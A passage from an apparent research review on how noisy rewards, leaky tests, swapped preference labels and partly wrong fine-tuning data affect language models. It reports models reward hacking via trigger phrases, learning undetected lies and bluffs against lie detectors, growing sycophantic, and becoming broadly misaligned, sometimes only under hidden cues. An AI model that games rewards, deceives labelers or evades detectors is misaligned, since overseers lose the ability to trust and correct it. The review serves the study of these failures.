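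Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than models trained on the larger set of tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that were wrongly accepted barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

The small difference is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because training improved the models by only about two points on the new problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain. The 15% figure also overstates the noise. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger set and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set or unclear task requirements.

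The absence of growth is more informative, since "python" took over within a few hundred steps. Both kinds of error were fully reliable, and the model could already produce what the verifier wrongly accepted in each case. Zhang found that untrained models made most of the same characteristic mistakes. The results probably differed because "python" earned reward on every problem, while a gap in one task's tests rewards only certain wrong programs for that task, so the model could not earn all of these rewards with a single habit. For the mistake that earned the most false rewards, the 55 wrong programs that Zhang confirmed were all different.

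The group comparison in GRPO also limits the effect. When right and wrong programs both pass, they get the same reward, so training favors neither over the other. Training favored wrong programs over everything else only when every passing program in a group was wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with at least one pass.

Small models from two other families, DeepSeek and Llama, gave similar results, and Zhang extended their training to 800 steps without finding any growth. However, the Llama test would have missed a rise of four percentage points more often than not. The experiments also don't rule out that a larger model trained for much longer could memorize which wrong programs pass on which tasks.

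The tasks that would produce false rewards were easy to identify before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger test set. This share correlated closely with where false rewards occurred during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the tasks this check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the false rewards.

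### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi sorted their survey results by type of error and found a fairly regular pattern. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that it cannot trigger cause a gradual or limited loss. They conclude that the structure of the errors determines which outcome occurs, and the error rate determines how much is lost.

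A logic-puzzle study in the survey supports the explanation for the leaky tests. Models had to find a rule that sorts examples into classes, but the verifier, an ordinary program, checked only whether the examples ended up in the right classes. The models learned to list the class of each example instead of looking for a rule. From about step 250, their reward kept rising while their true performance stalled. The verifier checked too little, as in the MBPP experiment, but here one shortcut worked on every puzzle.

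AI judges can also have weaknesses of this kind. When researchers planted eight biases in such judges, models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps.

One exception to the pattern is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped at random, although J was 0.4 and theory predicts only slower learning. There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because the surest evidence that a model can exploit an error is that it did. Egashira and colleagues' experiment with phrases is valuable here because they measured frequency and conditional advantage before training.

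The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 training studies use a Qwen model, and effects specific to that family could be mistaken for general rules. In one study, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. One suspected reason is that the test was in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model could complete the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for a Llama model. The experiments with trigger words and leaky tests are less exposed to these concerns, because both included models from other families and the arithmetic problems were new.

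### What makes one behavior more fragile than another

A behavior is fragile when errors in the supervision reward an easier alternative that the model can already produce. The alternative does the most damage if it works across many prompts, earns reward more reliably than the intended behavior, and usually accompanies wrong responses.

The structure of the errors can reverse a ranking based on error rates. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad responses for one behavior, scattered across unrelated mistakes, and 1% for another, all of which open with the same phrase. The model will probably learn the first behavior somewhat more slowly than it would without the errors. The second may stop improving altogether once the phrase becomes common, even though its error rate started out ten times lower.

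Fragility therefore depends on the model as well as the behavior. One model may often use a shortcut that another never tries. A developer can estimate fragility before training by sampling responses from the model, finding those the verifier wrongly accepts, and checking whether they have something in common. This method is weakest for shortcuts too rare to appear in the sample.

### A dispute about human error

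These results bear on an older argument on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue between Doomimir, a pessimist, and Simplicia, an optimist. Doomimir argues that human raters will make mistakes because they approve of what looks good to them, so training favors a system that models the rating process over one that adopts the intended goals. Simplicia finds this plausible in theory, but she points out that image classifiers can learn handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the right label is slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings should then do more than slightly reduce an AI system's performance, and Doomimir does not answer directly.

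The pessimists' argument relies on a claim from the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that human mistakes follow regular patterns, so a capable learner will pick up the mistakes along with the intended lesson. If people mislabeled some kind of input most of the time, even a digit classifier would learn the wrong label for it.

Simplicia's analogy holds for random errors, which lowered Qwen's score on the arithmetic task by only a few points even at a rate of 50%, but it fails in the "python" experiment. The verifier in that experiment accepted every right answer, and its false-positive rate can start very low in runs that collapse, so most verdicts were correct at first. However, a model in reinforcement learning, unlike a classifier with a fixed dataset, can turn a rare error into the usual case, so starting with mostly correct verdicts does not guarantee that a run will avoid collapse.

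Models can learn regular errors, but regularity alone is not enough to cause serious harm. Rejecting all English answers is a perfectly regular error, and both models worked around it. Rewarding the phrase "Let me verify" every time did no damage. The leaky tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, and the models did not exploit them more as training went on.

The experiments test only part of the pessimists' argument. Pessimists worry mainly about much more capable systems, which might find errors that a small model never encounters. The collapses also don't show that the models learned to predict what the verifier would approve, because training could have caused them just by reinforcing a habit that happened to earn reward.

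The harm from errors in human ratings depends largely on whether the same bias appears across many topics. A rater's mistake about one obscure fact is like a gap in one task's tests. But a preference for confident answers causes the same error on almost every subject, and a language model can already sound confident about all of them.

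## Honesty and other preferences under wrong labels and rewards

No program can check honesty or helpfulness the way a test suite checks code, so developers mostly teach these behaviors with preference pairs. Wrong labels in those pairs then affect the language model through a reward model, which developers usually judge by its pairwise accuracy. That accuracy can stay nearly the same even after wrong labels have done real damage.

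### Why accuracy hides the damage

Wu's two reward models, whose reward margins halved at 16.3% and 32.6% swapped pairs, learned from 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness. The smaller model's results on 8,552 held-out pairs were:

| Swapped pairs | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently than after clean training |
|---|---|---|
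| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy moves so little partly because gains and losses cancel. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model changed its ranking on 11% of the test pairs. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. The swaps did not cause all of these changes, because two clean runs would also disagree on some pairs. Accuracy with clean labels was only about 67%, which left many pairs that could change in either direction.

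The effect of a smaller margin depends on how the developer uses the scores. With a fixed KL penalty and unscaled rewards, halving every margin has the same effect as doubling the penalty. GRPO rescales the rewards, which cancels the effect of shrinking every margin by the same factor. Picking the best of several responses depends only on how the scores rank them.

Wu tested this last use. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the response it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored the picks. Picking with the clean model improved the score by 0.335 over a random response. The improvement shrank as the share of swapped pairs grew and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model's scores for its own picks rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

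Fully trained models also seem to lose more from wrong labels than reward-model accuracy suggests. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a variant of DPO. With the original labels, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, rose from 17.1% to 32.1%. With the labels swapped in a random 20% of the pairs, it rose to only 25.1%, which is 53% of the original gain. At the same swap rate, the accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model fell by 2.5 points.

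Wu estimates that 10–15% of pairs were already mislabeled before the swaps. If the swaps were equally likely to hit right and wrong labels, the margins halved when about 23–26% and 36–38% of all pairs were mislabeled.

The effect also depended on which pairs were swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, most of the signal remained, but swapping the 30% with the smallest margins, the close calls, nearly eliminated it in both models. This is surprising because a close call should contain little information, whether or not its label is correct. Wu suggests that close calls drive much of the learning but did not test this. If the result holds up, human labeling errors would be especially harmful, because people probably make most of them on close calls.

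### Whether people notice a wrong label

Wu also tested whether people would catch such errors. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. Four times for each worker, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The workers noticed the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never noticed one.

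Psychologists call this choice blindness. In 21% of the cases, people defended the response they had rejected by citing details that appeared only in that response. In another 35%, the explanation fitted the original choice, but the person did not object. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either response.

Choice blindness suggests that asking annotators to review their own labels would catch few errors, but it does not itself put swapped labels into a dataset, because an ordinary labeling platform would have stored the first click. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is more direct evidence that many of these preferences are unstable.

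### Four behaviors at the same noise rate

HH-RLHF mixes several behaviors, so it can't show which of them breaks first. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, compared four behaviors by corrupting 5% of preference pairs against one of them at a time. They trained 22 models, now mostly outdated, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A separate reward model scored the results. In their data, truthfulness is roughly whether statements are correct, and honesty is roughly whether the model admits what it doesn't know. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual models:

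| Behavior | Average loss (points) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 43 | 21–58 |
| Instruction-following | 37 | 15–48 |
| Truthfulness | 12 | 2–20 |
| Honesty | 5 | 0.2–12 |

Honesty appears to be the least fragile of the four, but the experiment did not test random noise. The noise rate was 5% over all pairs but close to 100% on a marked set of prompts, and the losses occurred only on those prompts. Scores on other prompts typically changed by less than two points. No behavior could be expected to withstand nearly 100% noise, so the table shows how far each one fell but not how much noise each could tolerate.

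The size of the fall also depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ. If both are about equally honest, swapping their labels teaches little dishonesty. Small models may not have learned to tell honest responses from dishonest ones. In the Qwen2.5 family, honesty fell by 0.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 11.6 at 14 billion and 10.5 at 32 billion.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theory for swaps that really are random. They assume that prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, one for each preferred answer. If the clusters are far enough apart, a limited amount of training gives almost no errors on new prompts as long as the swap rate stays below

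½ − (a constant) × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of pairs and γ measures how tight each cluster is. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 makes the subtracted term seven times smaller, while lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 makes it 2.5 times larger. A preference that matches a distinction the model already represents clearly should therefore tolerate swap rates close to one half, while a subtle preference needs more data to do the same.

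Methods designed for random swaps do little against other kinds of error. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, one such method, rDPO, reduced the average loss only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. When Cho and colleagues swapped 20% or more of the pairs according to response length, a second method, Dr. DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Training honesty with an imperfect lie detector

Honesty labels can be systematically wrong, because a labeler who misses a lie may prefer it to the truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied lie detectors as a possible remedy. They built about 65,000 prompts, each with one truthful and one deceptive response, and trained a detector on the internal activations of a Llama model. Simulated experts reviewed the responses the detector flagged, and simulated cheap labelers handled the rest.

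The cheap labelers preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the experts preferred a flagged lie about 12% of the time. If the detector's hit rate, the share of lies it flags, is h, the lie wins in a fraction 0.12h + 0.73(1 − h) of the pairs. The third column below comes from this formula:

| Training method | Hit rate | Pairs in which the lie wins | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
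| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

At a hit rate of 57%, labelers preferred the truthful response in 62% of comparisons, yet the trained model lied in 93% of its responses. If the same number of labels had been wrong at random, the reward model would still have scored the truth higher. But the labelers mostly rejected flagged lies and mostly preferred unflagged ones, so the reward model could learn to rank unflagged lies above the truth. GRPO then reinforces the responses that score highest.

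Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their responses once the hit rate fell below roughly 70–75%, the point where the lie wins in 27–30% of pairs. With DPO, the share of lies rose gradually as the hit rate fell and stayed under 25% at realistic hit rates. Unlike DPO, GRPO samples new responses during training and reinforces the kinds that earn reward.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty kept the rate of lying near zero, but with a coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies. When it caught 91%, the coefficient made much less difference. Although a penalty can make the loss from noise permanent in the theory of random errors, here it protected the intended behavior because it kept the model close to a starting point that was already mostly honest.

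A reward model that predicted the labelers' rewards more accurately generally led to more deception at the same hit rate, because those rewards favored undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave recommend hit rates above 90%, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model, methods like DPO that explore little, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labeling. They simulated the labelers and used only one dataset, so the exact thresholds may not hold in other settings.

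### Larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty so that training moved every model about equally far from its starting point. At a hit rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest, even though a more capable model might be better at finding the lies that labelers miss. Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters followed a similar but noisier trend.

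The trend is reliable only at hit rates of 80% or more, and few of the experiments used the largest model. It came from larger models lying less before reinforcement learning began, not from better reward models. At hit rates of 80% or less, larger reward models were more likely to score an undetected lie above the truth, but the lower initial rate of lying more than made up for this.

One likely reason the rate was as high as 14%, even with a detector that catches 99% of lies, is that the simulated experts made mistakes too, so lies still won about one comparison in eight. The first stage of training fine-tuned the models on the winning responses, including those lies.

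Hit rates this high are practical only if the detector rarely flags honest responses. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, at a 90% hit rate, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen, which would send a large share of honest responses to expensive reviewers.

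False alarms did much less harm to the trained model than missed lies. A cheaper version of the method skipped expert review and gave every flagged response a negative reward, so each false alarm became a false negative. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way was no more deceptive than under the standard method, even with about half of honest responses flagged. For honesty, as for arithmetic, rewarding the wrong behavior did far more damage than failing to reward the right one.

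### When bluffing pays

A reward can also make a model dishonest even when no one is fooled. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) deliberately reward an unchecked claim, so they study reward design rather than accidental noise. But such a reward works like a verifier's false positive, and their model predicts when it will undermine honesty.

One of their tasks asks whether a Python function is correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which tests can't fully confirm. The reward is r for a confirmed failing input and b for every answer of "correct". On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. The honest answer pays only if the model finds a failing input, which happens with probability p. Training favors the answer with the higher average reward, so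 honesty should survive if

p × r / b > 1

For example, with p = 0.7 and b = 1, r has to be above 1.43 in GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts the threshold.

The same rule applies to admitting failure. On grade-school math, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model that is right 70% of the time gets more reward on average by answering as long as λ is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Under a harsher penalty, it should learn to say "I don't know" even on problems it can solve.

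For code, the threshold is not 1 from the start because the two verdicts are coupled. On correct programs, "correct" is the right answer, and training the model to give it there also makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this coupling from the model's gradients. It turns the condition into

p̃ × r / b > 1 + κ

where κ is the relative strength of the pull from correct programs, and p̃ is the success rate weighted toward the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Before training, this puts the threshold for both code models at about pr/b = 2.1. As the model learns to recognize correct programs, κ shrinks and the threshold falls toward 1. A run that starts between 1 and 2.1 therefore moves toward bluffing first and recovers later. At 1.25, honesty on code fell almost to zero and was still climbing when training ended.

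In the other direction, if the reward for the honest verdict is too large, the model starts to call correct programs buggy. The predicted limit for the two code models was a reward ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, they recognized correct programs about as often as before training (79% and 78% of the time), but at 3 those rates fell to 45% and 52%.

The table gives the measured limits for five of the seven conditions. The third task is to judge whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and bluffing there means claiming that it does without a valid proof. "Survives" means the model still gives the honest verdict, or still answers the math problems, at least 60% of the time.

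| Task | p before training | Every run collapses at pr/b = | Every run survives at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Math, answering or abstaining | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also survived, because the model's success rate rose during training. The race in the title is whether the model gets better at honest attempts before it stops making them. On two-step proofs, all four runs at 0.95 recovered, as did one of two at 0.93.

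A control experiment comes closest to a test of noise. It rewarded honest attempts at random, regardless of validity (J = 0), keeping the average reward equal to what the checker gave at the start. All nine such runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a real checker, five survived and two ended between survival and collapse.

Rewarding only valid proofs at first also helped. On three-step proofs, a model trained this way and then switched to a ratio of 0.92 (measured by its original success rate) ended up 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained at that ratio from the start.

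The rule also implies a noise threshold, though the paper doesn't derive one. Suppose the tests miss a fraction m of buggy programs, both verdicts earn the same reward, and the model can't tell which bugs the tests will miss. Ignoring the coupling, a bluff is rewarded with probability m and an honest attempt with probability p, so bluffing earns more on average when m exceeds p. A model that finds 70% of bugs stays honest until the tests miss 70% of them, but one that finds only 10% starts to bluff at 10%. The same intended behavior would therefore break at much lower noise on hard problems than on easy ones.

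The experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most entries in the table come from a single run. In the logic task, a classifier fitted to the model's activations before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds of problem almost perfectly after the model collapsed. Training had therefore changed the models' outputs more than their internal representation of the truth.

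### How a small bias becomes sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Labelers may encourage this unintentionally, perhaps because agreement seems friendlier or because they share the belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how optimization enlarges such a bias.

Suppose labelers who compare an agreeing response with a correcting one pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the standard statistical model of preferences, the reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/β). For a model that agrees 30% of the time at first, and assuming equal rewards for all agreeing responses and for all correcting ones, the final shares would be:

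| Labelers prefer agreement in | Final share of agreement, β = 0.1 | Final share of agreement, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of comparisons | 5% | 0.3% |
| 51% of comparisons | 39% | 54% |
| 55% of comparisons | 76% | 98% |

A shift from 45% to 55% of labels turns a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs into one that usually does. Randomly swapping fewer than half of the labels could not do this.

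Shapira and colleagues prove more general versions of this result. Under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise it even if corrections score better on average. The change is small when the starting model almost always agrees or almost never does, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection.

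Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can create the bias. These may be a tiny part of a preference dataset, so a low average noise rate offers little reassurance, as in the maze where the cheese was almost always in the corner.

To see how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Public reward models scored agreement higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several new responses, sycophancy rose with the number of candidates on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They also derived a penalty on agreement that would prevent this rise in sycophancy with the smallest possible change to the model, but did not test it in training.

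AI judges would not necessarily remove the bias. In another of Wu's experiments, 13 language models chose between two responses, and the user then told them that the other one was much better. The median model switched its choice 91% of the time. Most of these models are now old, and newer judges may switch less often.

### Whether honesty itself is fragile

Little of this evidence suggests that honesty is unusually sensitive to random errors. It declined the least in Fu and colleagues' comparison, though that test may be weak evidence. Im and Li's theory implies that a preference should tolerate many swapped labels when the model clearly separates the two kinds of response. Honesty meets this condition, at least for lies that contradict facts in the prompt, since a simple classifier on the model's activations can tell honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly. Most assistants also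 start out mostly honest, so training only has to preserve the behavior.

Honesty failed when a dishonest alternative earned more reward. That alternative was an undetected lie in the lie-detector experiments, a bluff in the code task, and agreement with the user in the sycophancy tests. Each of these works across many prompts and is easy for a language model to do. The same two features made errors exploitable in the arithmetic experiments.

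Honesty is hard to separate completely from the errors in its labels. Labelers usually reject the lies they recognize, so the lies that earn reward are mainly convincing ones, whereas misclicks don't depend on the response. Better-informed labelers would reward fewer lies, but on questions that no available labeler can judge, labelers will tend to favor whatever sounds right.

A cleaner test could be to swap 38% of the labels in Cundy and Gleave's dataset at random and repeat their GRPO training on the same model. In their experiment, lies won 38% of the comparisons when the hit rate was 57%, and the trained model nearly always lied. With random swaps, theory predicts that the model would stay mostly honest. If it became deceptive anyway, that would be the first good evidence in these experiments that honesty is fragile in itself.

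## Fine-tuning on data that is partly wrong

Wrong examples in fine-tuning data can make a model worse at the subject they cover and can also harm its conduct in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programs with undisclosed security flaws, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The two kinds of damage do not necessarily appear at the same noise rate.

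### Skill and conduct in the same models

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) measured both answer quality and conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on code, finance, health and law, with 6,000 examples per run, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The errors were either obvious or subtle, except in code, where all were obvious. A language model graded answers to 100 new questions in each domain on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous. To test conduct, the researchers asked questions from outside the domain and counted the answers that a judge rated 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of "evil".

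The table shows the results for obviously wrong examples. A bad answer is one graded poor or dangerous. The shares for finance and health are calculated from the published counts.

| Wrong examples | Bad answers, code | Bad answers, finance | Bad answers, health | Bad answers, law | "Evil" answers, finance model | "Evil" answers, law model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
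| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (Untuned GPT-4o) | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the share of wrong examples rises, the models lose skill in their own domain before they give "evil" answers elsewhere. With half the examples wrong, all four models give some bad answers in their domain, but the finance and law models still give no "evil" ones outside it. With 75% wrong, the law model gives 46% as many bad answers as it does with 90% wrong, but only 8% as many "evil" ones. In the most extreme case, the code model's skill declines steadily, but it gives no "evil" answers even when 90% of its examples are wrong.

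The paper contradicts itself about data that is 10–25% wrong. According to the abstract, such data dramatically lowers skill but does not affect conduct. The results section reports no significant effect on either, while the discussion describes a steep drop in both. The tables mostly support the results section, because models tuned on this data give bad answers about as rarely as the untuned model. The paper's warnings are stronger than its numbers justify. Ouyang and Jin work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services company with a commercial interest in careful data curation.

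One measure, the number of finance questions answered excellently, did fall sharply, from 89 for untuned GPT-4o to 16 after fine-tuning on data that was 10% wrong. But the count was about the same at 25% wrong (14) and 50% wrong (17), so the errors probably did not cause the drop. Fine-tuning itself may have replaced GPT-4o's detailed answers with the plainer style of the examples. A run on entirely correct data would have settled this, but Ouyang and colleagues did not include one. The point marked "100% correct" in their graphs is the untuned model.

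The models also gave bad answers less often than they would have by reproducing their training mix. At 50% noise, they answered badly about 10% of the time. GPT-4o's existing knowledge probably helped. The test also ran at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. A model that assigns a 40% probability to bad advice might then give almost none. This setting makes a gradual change look more like a threshold.

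As the share of wrong examples dropped, bad answers fell more steeply with subtle errors than with obvious ones. In law, cutting the share from 90% to 75% reduced bad answers from 85% to 10% with subtle errors, but only from 90% to 41% with obvious ones. Subtle errors also led to more "evil" answers than obvious errors when 90% of examples were wrong (39% for the finance model and 47% for the law model), but fewer when 75% were wrong (5% and 0%). One possible reason is that the judge missed some of the subtler mistakes.

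The zeros for conduct are weaker evidence than they look. The published percentages fit a test of about 44 questions. If so, 2.3% is a single answer, and a model with a true rate of up to about 7% could still score zero. Some questions also test advice more than malice. A model trained on finance data that was 90% wrong recommended pouring water on burning oil, which is dangerous but could just mean that a habit of giving bad advice had spread beyond finance. That might help explain why training on code, which doesn't teach this habit, left conduct intact. The health results are unusable because the paper prints the finance figures in their place.

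The kind of mistake may explain why coding skill declined more slowly. A program with a security flaw is mostly correct, while the bad financial advice was wrong throughout. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Havrilla and Iyer that found a similar pattern in reasoning examples. Language models tolerated many isolated errors, such as a single miscalculation, but even a few errors that corrupted every later step did serious harm.

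### A harmful character already in the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect answers. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were wrong when the errors were subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% when they were insecure code. They caution that 25% is not a safe limit, since deliberate data poisoning has worked with much smaller fractions.

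The two studies' results on code are hard to reconcile, since Ouyang and colleagues found no misalignment even at 90%. Their results on health can't be compared because of the misprinted table. Wang and colleagues suspect that code looks safer than it is, because a model trained on code tends to answer ordinary questions with more code, which their grader does not count as misaligned.

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers found the features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data and tested each by artificially strengthening or weakening it. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made ordinary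 GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning then strengthens whatever makes the training examples more probable. A malicious character makes bad health advice more probable, so strengthening it is an easy way to fit the data. That character also has views on money, politics and power, so the bad behavior spreads to those subjects.

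This account could produce a threshold even if the character grows stronger steadily. Suppose the odds of a malicious answer to an unrelated question start at 1 to e¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and each unit of training pressure multiplies them by e (about 2.7). The numbers are invented, but the shape of the result does not depend on them:

| Training pressure | Malicious answers |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25% |
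| 7 | 4.7% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 10 | 50% |

A short test would find nothing at a pressure of 4, although 40% of the change needed to reach even odds has already happened. This fits the measurements, in which the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active with 5% wrong data, for both code and health, while the misalignment score was still zero.

A small amount of correct data can also reverse misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 secure programs, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. About 98% of its fine-tuning examples across both stages were wrong, so the order of the examples can matter more than the overall fraction that are wrong.

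### Mixtures that hide the damage

A model fine-tuned on a mix of correct and faulty examples can do well on standard questions and still be misaligned on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%. Some misalignment remained in models trained on only 5% insecure code.

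The apparent threshold for harm depends mostly on the question asked. The standard test suggests that the model tolerates at least 90% bad data, while the coding prompt shows harm at 5%. For some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, and this pattern held across six training runs.

The structure of the mixture explains much of this. All the code was insecure and all the conversations were fine, so the noise rate on coding prompts stayed at 100% no matter how many conversations the researchers added. The model could therefore learn to limit its bad behavior to code. The OpenAI experiment mixed right and wrong answers within the same domain, so the model couldn't use the subject of a question to predict which kind of answer would follow.

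In a second experiment with a much narrower condition, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who knew only that 20% of the recipes were bad would have little reason to test conversations about fishing.

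Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from code. Wang and colleagues' quick repair may therefore have been less complete than their test suggested.

### Why equal fractions can do unequal harm

Even when every example is bad, some do much more damage than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions were misaligned. To estimate each example's contribution, they computed how training on it would change the probability of misaligned answers. They then retrained the model on selected parts of the data, 12 times for each selection.

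Training on one selected 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced misalignment rates of up to 60%. Another 5% produced only 20%. Removing the most influential fifth of the full dataset lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%. Deleting bad examples can thus make a model worse if the remaining ones are more harmful on average. (These datasets contained no good advice, so the 5% is a share of the bad examples, unlike the noise rates in the mixture experiments.)

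There is also no obvious way to spot the worst examples by reading them. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but the correlation was only moderate, and Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for the remaining variation. Part of the difference in influence is that some examples teach even the narrow task poorly. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on the full dataset.

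The most harmful examples also vary from model to model. For career and education advice, two different models' rankings of the examples were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas repeated runs of one model gave correlations of 0.75–0.85. A list of harmful examples made with one model is therefore an unreliable guide to which examples to clean for another.

Openly harmful data isn't necessarily the most damaging. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on four bad datasets and had the examples rated for how explicitly harmful they were:

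| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

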